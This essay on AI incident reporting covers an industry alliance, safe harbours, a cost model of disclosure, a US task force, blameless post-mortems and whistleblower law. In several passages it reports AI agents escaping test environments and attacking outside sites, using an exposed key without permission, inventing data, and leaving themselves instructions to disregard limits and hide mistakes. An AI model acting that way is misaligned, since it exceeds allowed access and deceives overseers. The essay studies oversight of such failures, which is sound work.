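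Members would also keep the evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's steps, the tools it called, and the permissions and credentials it had. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's reporting system. He compared the software harness around a model to an aircraft's flight recorder. NASA's system relies on people's own accounts of events short of an accident, while investigators use flight recorders after crashes. SAFE would combine the two kinds of evidence, which is sensible because an agent's records can show what happened even when nobody was watching. But detailed records also give a plaintiff more material to request than a pilot's report of a page or two.

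The draft calls for neutral governance, with representatives from across the AI industry and no single vendor in control of the findings. SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend controls that members could share. It might also publish tests and detection rules for others to reuse. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers".

Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who clipped the controlled airspace in California and later worked on technology and development at the United Nations, objects to that last arrangement in his CircleID article. He argues that NASA's system works because the recipient is public, has no commercial interest and does not regulate pilots. SAFE has no comparable public institution. He fears that its founders will define incidents according to their own concerns, and that those definitions will be hard for others to change later. He cites the body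 that coordinates internet addresses as a precedent. The process that created it began in 1998, and he reckons it took until 2016 to gain international legitimacy.

Accascina wants public institutions to help write the definitions and to distribute lessons once identifying details are removed. He does not want governments to have a veto or to read confidential reports. His request seems modest, and it would require little of SAFE. But SAFE would still lack one advantage NASA has, which is that pilots file reports partly because the FAA has promised to waive certain penalties. Public institutions limited to this role could not promise that to an AI developer.

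SAFE has no formal safe harbour. The alliance expects companies to take part anyway because cybersecurity firms already share information about threats. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback". But a SAFE member would often be describing harm that its own agent did to someone else, whereas a bank that warns other banks about a hacker is describing a crime against itself.

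Sharing between cybersecurity firms also has legal protection under a 2015 US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, the law was due to expire in December 2026. Legal protection may not be enough, however. Serbu (2015), a reporter for Federal News Radio, noted that when the White House proposed liability protection for companies that shared such data, the Department of Homeland Security conceded that settling the legal questions would not automatically lead companies to share data.

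OpenAI and Anthropic did not belong to the alliance when it published the draft, and Cybersecurity Dive wrote that it was unclear how much support the proposal would get. Their absence is serious because most of the failures disclosed in 2026 involved their models. In July, SAFE could have received Hugging Face's account of an unknown attacker, but it would not have received OpenAI's account of a model under test. OpenAI's account was the one that led Anthropic to search its own records. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which includes the leading developers but has a narrower scope than the proposed SAFE channel.

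In August, SAFE was a non-binding draft open for comment. On 30 November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report after an agent breaks out. SAFE may have progressed by then, but it had not become the general rule.

### Protection from whom?

People use "safe harbour" loosely for several protections that different bodies have to grant. A company with one of them may still be exposed in other ways.

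Any of the four recipients can promise **confidentiality**, and SAFE would promise it for members' first reports. A promise alone does not override a court order. NASA keeps no record of who sent a report, but an organisation that wants to check repairs 90 days later has to know which developer was responsible for them.

**An exemption from records requests** stops journalists, competitors and others from using freedom-of-information law to obtain a report from a government body. Reports to Denmark's aviation authority fell by half after it had to open them to the public. An amendment on the website of the House Rules Committee (2026) shows how the US Congress might word such an exemption. Officials at the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would have to withhold certain submissions from the public "without discretion", but they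 could still use the information to ask a court for an injunction.

A private exchange needs no exemption from freedom-of-information laws, which generally cover only public bodies. It does need **legal privilege**, which keeps a report out of a lawsuit. The Patient Safety Act gives American hospitals this privilege, but a private exchange cannot create it by contract. Without a new law, someone suing a SAFE member could ask the court for the member's copy of its report.

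**A waiver of penalties** covers only the penalties that the regulator granting it controls. The FAA controls the penalty pilots probably fear most, losing their licence. An American AI developer might face penalties from the Justice Department, the FTC, the Securities and Exchange Commission and state officials. A waiver from one of them would give little protection unless the others joined it or a law bound them all.

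**A safe harbour** protects outside researchers who find faults in a company's systems. In January 2026 HackerOne, which connects organisations with security researchers, published a standard promise for companies to make to people who test their AI. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, a company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith research as authorised, take no legal action against the researcher, and relax terms of service that would forbid the work. The company also agrees to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised research.

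The promise applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. A researcher who tests the company's chatbot for dangerous answers could rely on it. But the researchers who found 18,000 posts by OpenAI's agents were reading somebody else's wiki, and OpenAI could not have authorised them to test that site. The promise also gives the company no protection. If anything, it makes outsiders more likely to discover a failure that the company has kept quiet about, which makes keeping quiet less worthwhile.

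### When a company would report

Suppose that reporting a failure would cost a company *R* in fines, lawsuits and lost business. If the company stays silent, there is a chance *p* that somebody else exposes the failure. Exposure would cost it *D*, which is larger than *R* because the company would then have to answer for the silence as well as the failure. A company that cares only about money reports when

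*R* < *pD*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting would cost the company $20 million (*R*), exposure after staying silent would cost it $60 million (*D*), and the chance of exposure is 20 per cent (*p*). The expected cost of silence is 20 per cent of $60 million, or $12 million. That is less than the cost of reporting, so the company stays silent, even though exposure would cost it three times as much as reporting. It would report only if the chance of exposure rose above one in three.

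| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | 20% × $60 million = $12 million | Silent |
| Halve the cost of reporting | $10 million | 20% × $60 million = $12 million | Report |
| Double the chance of exposure | $20 million | 40% × $60 million = $24 million | Report |
| Halve the cost of reporting and of exposure | $10 million | 20% × $30 million = $6 million | Silent |
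| Add a $50 million deposit, lost on exposure | $20 million | 20% × $110 million = $22 million | Report |

If both costs are halved, the company still stays silent. A law that reduced the cost of AI failures for all companies would therefore not encourage reporting in this case, because it would benefit silent companies as well as those that report. The protection has to depend on the company having reported.

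A deposit would instead make silence more expensive. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper first published in 2024, suggests that developers could support their voluntary commitments by paying a sum before joining a reporting scheme and getting it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. With the figures above, a company would have to stand to lose more than $40 million for silence to be the worse choice. Few companies are likely to volunteer that much, so a law would probably have to require a deposit of this size.

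To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI recommends a trial of safe harbours, which would lower *R*. It also calls for developers to preserve specified data, for more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something, and for independent investigations of the more serious events, all of which would raise *p*. If outsiders could trace an agent to its developer within hours, a company would have much less to gain by waiting. Each kind of measure also reduces how much of the other is needed, because a company that expects exposure needs less protection before it will report.

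Hardly anything raises *p*, the chance of exposure, enough to make companies report near misses. If an agent's mistake harmed nobody and left no trace outside the company, *p* might be 2 per cent. Exposure of a harmless mistake would probably cost the company less than $60 million, so the expected cost of silence would be at most $1.2 million. At those odds, a company would report only if reporting cost almost nothing. Shrishak's proposed near-miss database would lower the cost of reporting, though not to zero.

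Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, points out that air traffic controllers and military radar operators can see what aircraft are doing without anybody's report, whereas an AI oversight body that relies on developers for evidence lacks that leverage. He asked what SAFE could offer developers, and Accascina replied that it would at least provide a common system of record. That is useful to everyone else, but it barely changes *R* or *p* for the developer that has to file.

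The sum does not explain every disclosure. A spam filter had caught the false police tip in Philadelphia, so the chance that anyone would trace it to Anthropic must have been small, but Anthropic told the police anyway. It may have valued a reputation for candour, felt obliged to tell them, or expected outside reviewers to find the record. The sum also assumes that the company knows about the failure. A developer that fears what it would have to report can choose not to search its records, so lowering *R* might do as much good by encouraging searches as by encouraging reports.

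### The US task force's two approaches

On 4 October 2026, President Trump set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Within a week it had to respond to Anthropic's disclosure of the visa forms and the police tip. It announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the task force called this a critical national-security duty and demanded that Anthropic be fully open with everyone affected and the public. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

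The demand had no stated penalty or way to check compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that on 15 October the task force adopted its charter and asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks, including the control of models and who is responsible for them. The task force also put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing how companies would report to the government, Hoefer writes. It has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in February 2027.

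The task force's leaders at first talked mainly about enforcement. MeriTalk (2026) quotes Clayton as saying on 17 October that Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat", and reports that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. Scott Kupor, a vice chair, said it would work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission to apply existing law. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that legal experts cautioned this would be difficult, because the laws on product liability and hacking were not written with AI models in mind.

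Clayton was right to insist that Anthropic help the organisations its models had affected. But the warning went to a company that had reported itself, so a developer with a similar failure in its records could reasonably conclude that reporting had become riskier. The warning should also have made staying silent riskier, but with no stated penalty and no inspections, developers had little reason to think it had.

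In November the task force seemed to change course, though accounts differ on whom it meant to protect. Bloomberg, citing an unnamed official, reported that the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* repeats that account and presents it as a shift from punishment to incentives.

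Two other accounts describe relief for the victims of attacks. Reuters reported, in a story carried by CNA and based on an official statement, that task force members met on 12 November and discussed how to get providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Michael spoke separately about national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force was encouraging regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

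The narrower reading has better support, because it rests on an official statement and not only on an anonymous official. Under that reading, Hugging Face might have received relief in July after OpenAI's agents attacked it, but OpenAI would not have. It would therefore be wrong to cite the November meeting as an American safe harbour for developers that report their own models' failures.

Even the relief for victims might do little to encourage reporting. If regulators spare a company whether or not it reports an attack, the company loses less by reporting, but it also loses less if the attack is exposed some other way, as in the fourth row of the table. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos y* (2026) adds that the government's statement did not make clear which sectors would have to report, or whether reporting would be voluntary. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety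 Requirements* notes that several bipartisan bills before Congress also included incident reporting requirements, but none had become law as of late November.

### Should a company get immunity?

Supporters of immunity argue that developers will not disclose evidence that their opponents could use to sue them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends that regulation protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. In effect, the public would give up some penalties in return for information it would otherwise never get. It would give up less than it seems to if companies that stay silent mostly escape punishment anyway.

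Aviation is a weaker precedent for giving AI developers immunity than its advocates suggest. The FAA's waiver spares pilots from penalties for inadvertent mistakes, from which they gain little or nothing. Pilots also have a strong reason to be careful, since a bad enough mistake could kill them. Immunity for AI developers would protect firms that profit from releasing a model sooner or testing it less. The prospect of paying for harm is one of a company's main reasons to be careful, and immunity would weaken it.

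That prospect matters more where other rules are weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which a government body must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it. If the evaluation runs past its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway. In the institute's view, liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, would give the developer's other obligations force. Immunity would remove that liability while leaving the weak evaluation in place. Flores also objects that lawmakers and voters would be reluctant to offer AI companies such a deal after the summer's failures.

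Some bills that resemble this bargain would not bring in reports. According to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits under new GOP*, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed in June 2025 to protect AI developers from many lawsuits over mistakes their software makes. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals who used the software would remain responsible for their work. In return, developers would have to publish how their systems work, and those that acted recklessly would get no protection. As reported, the bill would let a company earn its protection without disclosing any incidents, because a description of how a system works doesn't show how it later failed.

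A narrower bargain could leave victims' claims intact. Suppose that $8 million of the $20 million cost of reporting is compensation to the people the failure harmed, and the other $12 million is fines, legal fees and bad publicity. Silence still has an expected cost of $12 million. Regulators and lawmakers could get the company to report by cutting the fines, legal fees and publicity costs by a little over $8 million, without reducing the victims' compensation. If compensation came to $15 million, this bargain would fail, because compensation alone would cost more than silence. For harm on that scale, a legal duty to report with a heavy penalty for concealment makes more sense than a safe harbour.

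The case for immunity is therefore strongest for near misses. Nobody can claim compensation for harm that did not happen, the company has almost no other reason to report, and regulators who promise to waive fines give up penalties they would rarely have imposed. The case is weakest for severe harm, where victims have the most to lose and somebody else is more likely to reveal the failure anyway.

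A safe harbour also needs a rule for companies that keep having the same failure. The FAA refuses its waiver to a pilot with a violation in the past five years, but a company that runs thousands of agents could hardly go that long without one, so the same condition would exclude almost every frontier developer. The safe harbour could instead lapse when a company repeats a failure that it had reported and promised to fix. GovAI recommends that developers make plans to fix their failures and that somebody check whether they carry out those plans, which would provide the record such a rule needs. Under that rule, OpenAI could have had protection for an early report of the escape in May or June. When another model got out of its test environment in September, OpenAI would have had to show that the cause was different.

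## Running a blame-free channel inside an AI company

A developer can report only the failures it knows about, and it often depends on its own staff to notice them. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' message board weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise that agents were using one. The company needed a way for staff to get worrying observations to somebody who could act on them, which no promise from a regulator would have provided.

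### From a report to a repair

Suppose an engineer at an AI company sets up a hacking test on Monday evening. On Tuesday morning she finds that the test environment can reach the internet, and that the agent inside it has been sending requests to a stranger's website all night. Nothing seems broken. She closes the connection and has to decide whether to tell anyone.

An employee who reports a failure should only have to fill in one short form. She should not have to decide whether it is a safety or a security problem, because the oddest behaviour may be neither. OpenAI gave that as a reason its own staff were slow to see what the message board meant. Contractors need the form too, since outside firms run some of these tests.

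A named person then acknowledges the report, ideally on the same day. The EU's whistleblowing directive allows companies seven days, which is too long if similar agents are still running.

The team next preserves the evidence: the agent's transcript, its prompts, the network logs and the settings as they stood on Monday night. Rebuilding a faulty machine straight away, as engineers naturally want to, can erase those settings. In a September letter to OpenAI, US senator Blumenthal (2026) accused the company of changes that would make it harder to detect abuse and to repeat the investigations. The team should also store the reporter's name separately from the logs. This protects her identity only partly, because the logs will probably show who set up the test. An employer usually can't make an engineer anonymous the way NASA can a pilot, so how it treats her matters more.

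The severity rating should depend on what could plausibly have happened. If an AI spent a night sending unsupervised requests to a stranger's website, the incident deserves a high rating even if the site kept working. The rating determines whether other tests stop, so it has to be set within hours, preferably by someone with no deadline that depends on the test results.

After the investigators have worked out the causes, each repair gets one owner and a date. A repair has to be a change that people can tell is finished, such as preventing a test program from starting if it can reach an outside address, rather than a reminder like "Engineers should check network settings." Somebody then tells the engineer what has changed, or why nothing has.

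The last step is deciding whether to tell the public. The company should tell the website's owner first, whatever it decides. If it decides not to publish, it should record who made the decision and why, so that somebody can review it when a similar case turns up.

| Step | Common failure | Its sign |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Staff do not know which team wants the report | People describe problems in chat while the form stays almost empty |
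| Acknowledgement | An automatic reply, then silence | People who report once never report again |
| Preserving evidence | Somebody repairs the system before copying its settings | The timeline relies on people's memories |
| Severity rating | Staff rate the harm done, not the harm possible | Nearly every near miss gets the lowest rating |
| Analysis of causes | The analysis stops at one person's mistake | The main remedy is more training |
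| Corrective action | A whole team owns the repair, so nobody does | The same cause turns up in a later incident |
| Feedback | Staff close the report without telling the reporter | Reporters ask colleagues what became of it |
| Outside disclosure | Nobody makes the decision | An outsider publishes first |

### How software teams write a blameless post-mortem

Software companies have long used blameless post-mortems to analyse outages. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its guidance for the engineers who keep its services running, advises teams to decide in advance which events call for a post-mortem. Common triggers are an outage that users notice, any loss of data, an on-call engineer having to intervene, a slow recovery, and a monitoring failure, which usually means a person found the problem by hand. Anyone with a stake in an event can also ask for a post-mortem.

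The last of those triggers would suit AI companies well. When a person finds misbehaviour by an agent that the automated monitors missed, the company learns of a fault in both the agent and the monitoring.

At Google, the staff who write a post-mortem record what happened, what damage it did, how people responded, what caused it and what will prevent a repeat. They assume that everyone involved meant well and "did the right thing with the information they had". Senior engineers then check whether the draft includes the key data, examines the causes in enough depth and gives the repairs a suitable priority. Google considers an unreviewed post-mortem almost worthless. Staff share the finished post-mortem with all the colleagues who could use it, and new engineers re-enact old incidents in an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune.

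A blameless post-mortem still describes exactly what people did, but the investigators ask different questions about it. If they asked who erred on Monday evening, the answer would be the engineer, and the obvious remedy would be to warn her. That would leave the same trap for the next person who sets up a test.

If they ask why leaving the connection open made sense to her at the time, they learn more. The environment needs the internet at first, to download software. The command that closes the connection sometimes fails without an error message. The status page displays the setting the engineer requested, not the one in force, so on Monday evening it showed the environment as sealed. Each of these facts suggests something to repair.

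Dobbe takes the same view from Leveson, who regards an operator's error as a product of the operator's surroundings. Dobbe warns about hindsight bias, in which investigators look for what the operator did wrong and forget to ask what it was logical to do in the circumstances. According to Leveson, many accidents happen when the person or software in control has a picture of the system that is no longer accurate. The engineer thought the environment was sealed, so her decision to go home was reasonable.

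Leveson and Google differ over root causes. Google's reviewers ask whether an author has investigated deeply enough to find the root cause. Leveson distrusts that search because investigators who trace a chain of events tend to stop at a technical fault or someone's mistake and miss the wider conditions that allowed it. Here the chain might end at the misleading status page. An investigator following Leveson would also ask why the company runs hacking tests on machines that can reach the internet, and why nobody watches them overnight. This broader investigation takes longer, so a company might reserve it for severe or recurring failures.

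Google also rewards candour. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, an engineer described how a change he had made took down a critical service for four minutes, until he reversed it. He got a round of applause and two bonuses from his peers. Google recommends recognising good post-mortems in performance management, which seems to conflict with Dobbe's advice to keep the handling of failures out of performance reviews. A company could probably follow both if it gave people credit for a useful account and never counted their failures against them.

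The evidence that blame-free reporting works is thin. Google says it has fewer outages thanks to its post-mortems, but the chapter has no figures and no comparison with teams that didn't use them. Outages are also an easier case than AI near misses. Users notice when a service goes down, so the engineer responsible can rarely hide it, whereas the engineer on Tuesday morning could close the connection and say nothing.

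### The same open connection, judged three ways

Investigators in a post-mortem assume that people acted in good faith, but just culture allows a company to punish recklessness. The company therefore has to judge the engineer's conduct in a separate process run by different people, or nobody will speak freely to the investigators. The right response depends on facts not yet given in the story.

Suppose first that she typed the command to close the connection, but in the window for another test. This is an honest error. Her manager should console her, and the company should change the test program so that it can't start while the connection is open.

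Now suppose that the company's rules told her to try to reach an outside address before each test and confirm that the attempt failed. The check takes 40 minutes and often goes wrong for unrelated reasons, so her whole team has skipped it for months, and their manager has praised them for their speed. She knew she was breaking a rule but believed the environment was sealed. Skipping the check is a risky habit, so the manager should coach the whole team, including himself, and the company should shorten the check. If it punished only her, her colleagues would mostly learn to hide that they skip it.

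In the third version, a colleague shows her at nine o'clock that the agent is probing a stranger's login page. She understands that it may break in. But restarting the test would set her back a day, so she mutes the alert and goes home. This is recklessness, and the company should discipline her even though the agent didn't harm the website. The company should also ask why one person could mute that alert.

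If the agent in the first version had broken into a hospital, the engineer's error would still have been honest, and the right response would still be to console her. Few companies would find that easy with reporters asking who was responsible. It helps to write down the responses before anything happens and to have someone other than her manager apply them.

Real cases are rarely so easy to classify. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the alert and advised that the test could continue. If they sincerely thought it was safe, they were not reckless by ECRI's standard, though their judgement turned out badly. Managers can ask whether another competent engineer with the same information and deadline might well have done the same. If so, disciplining one person will not prevent the next case.

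An engineer who is unsure how the company would classify her conduct may keep quiet, as a pilot might if he can't tell whether the FAA will consider his mistake inadvertent. The FAA partly addresses this problem by never using a pilot's report as evidence against him. An AI company could make the same promise and still discipline a reckless engineer, because its logs usually contain the evidence it would need.

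### OpenAI's channel for reporting model behaviour

OpenAI set up its own channel after being criticised for keeping an incident quiet. Reuters reported in early September 2026 that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose it. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company promised to develop criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach.

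OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, with reports on six cases. Misalignment here means behaviour that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag an example and ask the company to make it public. Outlook India's *You Are Freed* explains that technical staff then investigate what happened, what remains uncertain, and whether an outside party needs a private warning before publication.

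*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks for disclosing incidents. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations have no fixed timetable, according to *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* (Gulf News).

The six cases all came from training, testing or research models:

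- An unreleased model added instructions to the summaries that it wrote to continue its own work, telling its later self to disregard its usual limits. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model left itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model looking for earnings figures for a California county found an exposed access key online and used it without permission. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made them up.
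- A model worked out the names of large lakes correctly. The user wanted a source, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that.
- Models in separate training runs used a shared software store to exchange questions and answers.
- Agents working together on a spreadsheet passed it around through a public file-hosting site, though the task allowed only local files.

OpenAI was slow to publish each of the cases whose dates are public. It found the altered summaries on 9 August, the instructions to hide mistakes on 9 July, and the access key and the lakes file on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. It took 38 days to publish even the most recent of these, more than twice the target for a minor investigation. The company called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc", as ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports, and admitted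 that it had often waited to publish several cases together.

A deadline can shorten only the delay after someone notices a failure, because employees can't report what nobody has noticed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the upload of the lakes file to October 2025, so OpenAI took about seven months to find it and almost four more to disclose it.

The channel could make a real difference for behaviour that staff have noticed. If somebody had flagged the message board on 26 May and OpenAI had treated it as a minor investigation, a public report would have been due on 11 June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's reviewers would still have had to consider it worth publishing. The framework is encouraging here because it favours disclosure even when staff are unsure how much an incident matters, and allows them to publish before they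 have fixed the behaviour.

OpenAI's framework is weaker on incidents that affect outsiders. These usually go on the slow track, and the company's legal and security obligations take precedence over its targets. There is good reason for this, since a report published too early could expose a victim's weakness to other attackers. But it means that the fixed deadlines apply mostly to cases in which OpenAI has nobody else to answer to. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before a long investigation ends, and how often it does so will be a fair test of the framework.

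The six reports do not show whether the channel works, because OpenAI had found the cases before it announced the channel. OpenAI also warned that the cases were neither a full list nor a guide to how often its models misbehave. The channel also covers what models do, which is less frightening to report than one's own mistake, but the two can overlap. An engineer who reports that an agent reached the internet may also be revealing that she left the connection open. Press accounts of the framework do not mention any promise about how OpenAI would treat her.

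### Channels at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic, Google and Meta do not appear to have published anything comparable, with deadlines for deciding what to disclose about a model's behaviour. Anthropic comes closest. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the officer in charge, and Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation. But much of what went wrong in 2026 might not count as a breach. The false police tip in Philadelphia, for example, does not seem to break any of the policy's commitments.

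Google's guidance on outages includes a blameless method, which its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, could use for failures by AI agents. It is not publicly known whether DeepMind does this. Google and Meta also have general helplines where employees can report misconduct, but an engineer with a strange transcript may not think of calling one because she doesn't suspect anybody of misconduct.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to run an anonymous internal channel, so all four companies should have one even if they don't advertise it. The channel only has to cover violations of SB 53 and dangers to the public from a catastrophic risk, so a company could comply and still give engineers nowhere to report an open connection that harmed nobody.

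### When managers do not listen

An internal channel can fail even if every employee uses it, because the managers who receive a report may decide to do nothing. In the wiki case, unnamed OpenAI employees acknowledged that they had known about the agents for weeks, according to Nolan (2026), and the company confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Under the September framework, an employee who thinks that OpenAI should disclose an incident but is overruled can take the matter to senior leadership. That helps if a middle manager made the decision, but it doesn't help much if senior leaders did. In that case, the employee needs someone outside the company to report to.

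Confidentiality agreements can close off that route. OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After this became public in May 2024, the company apologised and released former staff from the agreements. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies to give up such agreements and set up anonymous channels to their boards, regulators and independent experts. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws, which focus on illegal activity, were not enough because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

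SB 53 addresses part of that complaint. Frontier developers may not punish covered employees for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, and may not use contracts to prevent such reports. This protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what she reports. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The largest developers must also send monthly updates to anyone who uses the anonymous channel, and show the reports to their directors every quarter.

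The protection has three large gaps. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may exclude a contractor's staff and engineers who only maintain test machines. It uses the law's high threshold for catastrophe, and agents posting on an old wiki would fall far below that. It also does not cover going to the press, which is how the public learned that OpenAI's officials had known about the wiki.

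Other laws fill some of these gaps. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only if they reasonably believe somebody has broken a law or regulation. Federal securities rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. These laws offer little protection to people who report conduct that is dangerous but legal.

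Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblowing directive has protected employees and contractors who report breaches of the AI Act. It also protects people who go public after a regulator has failed to act in time, or who have good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. This protection is broader than California's, but the person must still be reporting a breach of the Act.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 with support from both parties, would go further in protecting people who report dangers that are legal. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let somebody steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Anyone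 who lost their job for reporting could get it back, with double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

If the bill had been law in June, an OpenAI employee who thought the company was mishandling the escaped agents and told a federal official would have had a reasonable claim to protection. An employee who reported concerns about the wiki would have had a much weaker claim, because posts on an abandoned website are hard to call a substantial danger.

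Companies can cover such cases without waiting for a law. A developer could write into its employment and contractor agreements that confidentiality never prevents someone from taking a safety concern to a named outside body, and that the company will not punish them for doing so, even if the concern is mistaken. A court could then enforce the promise, so it would reassure a nervous engineer more than a line in a staff handbook.

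## Sharing lessons without giving away company secrets

An engineer who takes a safety concern to an outside body may have to reveal how her company trains or tests its models. A company that shares a post-mortem has the same problem, which grows as the post-mortem becomes more useful. The details Hoefer lists, such as when the company learned of the failure and which safeguards fell short, help other developers but can also help a competitor or a plaintiff.

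### What a candid report can expose

Suppose an agent escapes from a hacking test through a flaw in a widely used program and then reads some customers' files. The developer's full report would describe how it had trained the agent, how the test worked, where the flaw was and what the files contained. It might also include a message in which an engineer dismissed the first alert. The company has reasons to keep all of these details secret, but the public shares only some of those reasons.

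| Content of the report | Whom secrecy protects | What the company can usually share |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Mainly the company, because rivals could copy them. Also the public, if they would help somebody build a dangerous model | The kind of training that led to the behaviour |
| Test design | Both, because a test loses its value once models have learned the answers | How the agent cheated or got out |
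| Unpatched weaknesses | Both, until somebody fixes them | A private warning at once, and the details after the repair |
| Customer data | Customers first, and the company's reputation with them | Almost everything except the data |
| Evidence for lawsuits | The company | The facts of what happened |

A company can often share a lesson without revealing all of its training methods. Anthropic told readers that rewarding a model for cheating had made it more likely to attack simulated outsiders, and it didn't need to explain everything else about how it trains Claude. Test design is harder to leave out. Some of the tasks in OpenAI's July test were impossible, which is probably part of why its agents looked for answers elsewhere. Other developers wouldn't have learned this if OpenAI had kept the whole test secret.

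Keeping evidence out of lawsuits protects the company and disadvantages anyone the failure harmed. The public benefits only indirectly, and only if the company would otherwise write nothing down. American law keeps a hospital's analysis of an error out of court but not the underlying facts, and a similar compromise might suit AI companies.

One passage can fall under several of these headings, and a company will naturally cite the most respectable one. If it still withholds the details of a flaw "for security reasons" months after everyone has installed the fix, the secrecy mostly protects the company from embarrassment.

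### What listed companies tell investors

Companies listed on a stock exchange have to tell investors about some kinds of bad news, so their filings might contain lessons about AI failures. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, published in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) measured how often such failures appear in these filings.

The researchers started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database. They kept those where they could match the system's developer or user to an American company that files reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. This left 307 incidents at 21 companies. Most of the others involved private companies, organisations that the researchers could not match with confidence, or no identifiable company. For each of the 307, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports from the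 12 months after the incident and recorded the most specific mention of it.

| Most specific mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

An investor could therefore have identified seven of the 307 incidents, or 2.3 per cent. Most involved a large bill or a legal dispute. Zillow, a property company, reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. None of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made errors appeared in the filings.

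A careless search is unlikely to explain the low figure. Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings in full for 40 of the incidents without a specific mention and found nothing they had missed. The category of legal consequences is less reliable, because a second coder classified all three cases differently. The total is between five and seven, depending on how those disagreements are resolved.

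The public already knew about the other 300 because the database draws on press reports, so the study does not show that companies concealed them. Companies must generally tell investors about an event only if a reasonable investor would think it important, and an embarrassing chatbot answer hardly changes Alphabet's value. No general American rule required companies to report AI incidents in those years. Some may have explained a failure on their own websites, which the study did not search. In 22 cases the company had merely hosted someone else's content or had no evident role in the failure. To measure concealment, researchers would need a list of failures that companies knew about and the public did not, which a database of press reports cannot provide.

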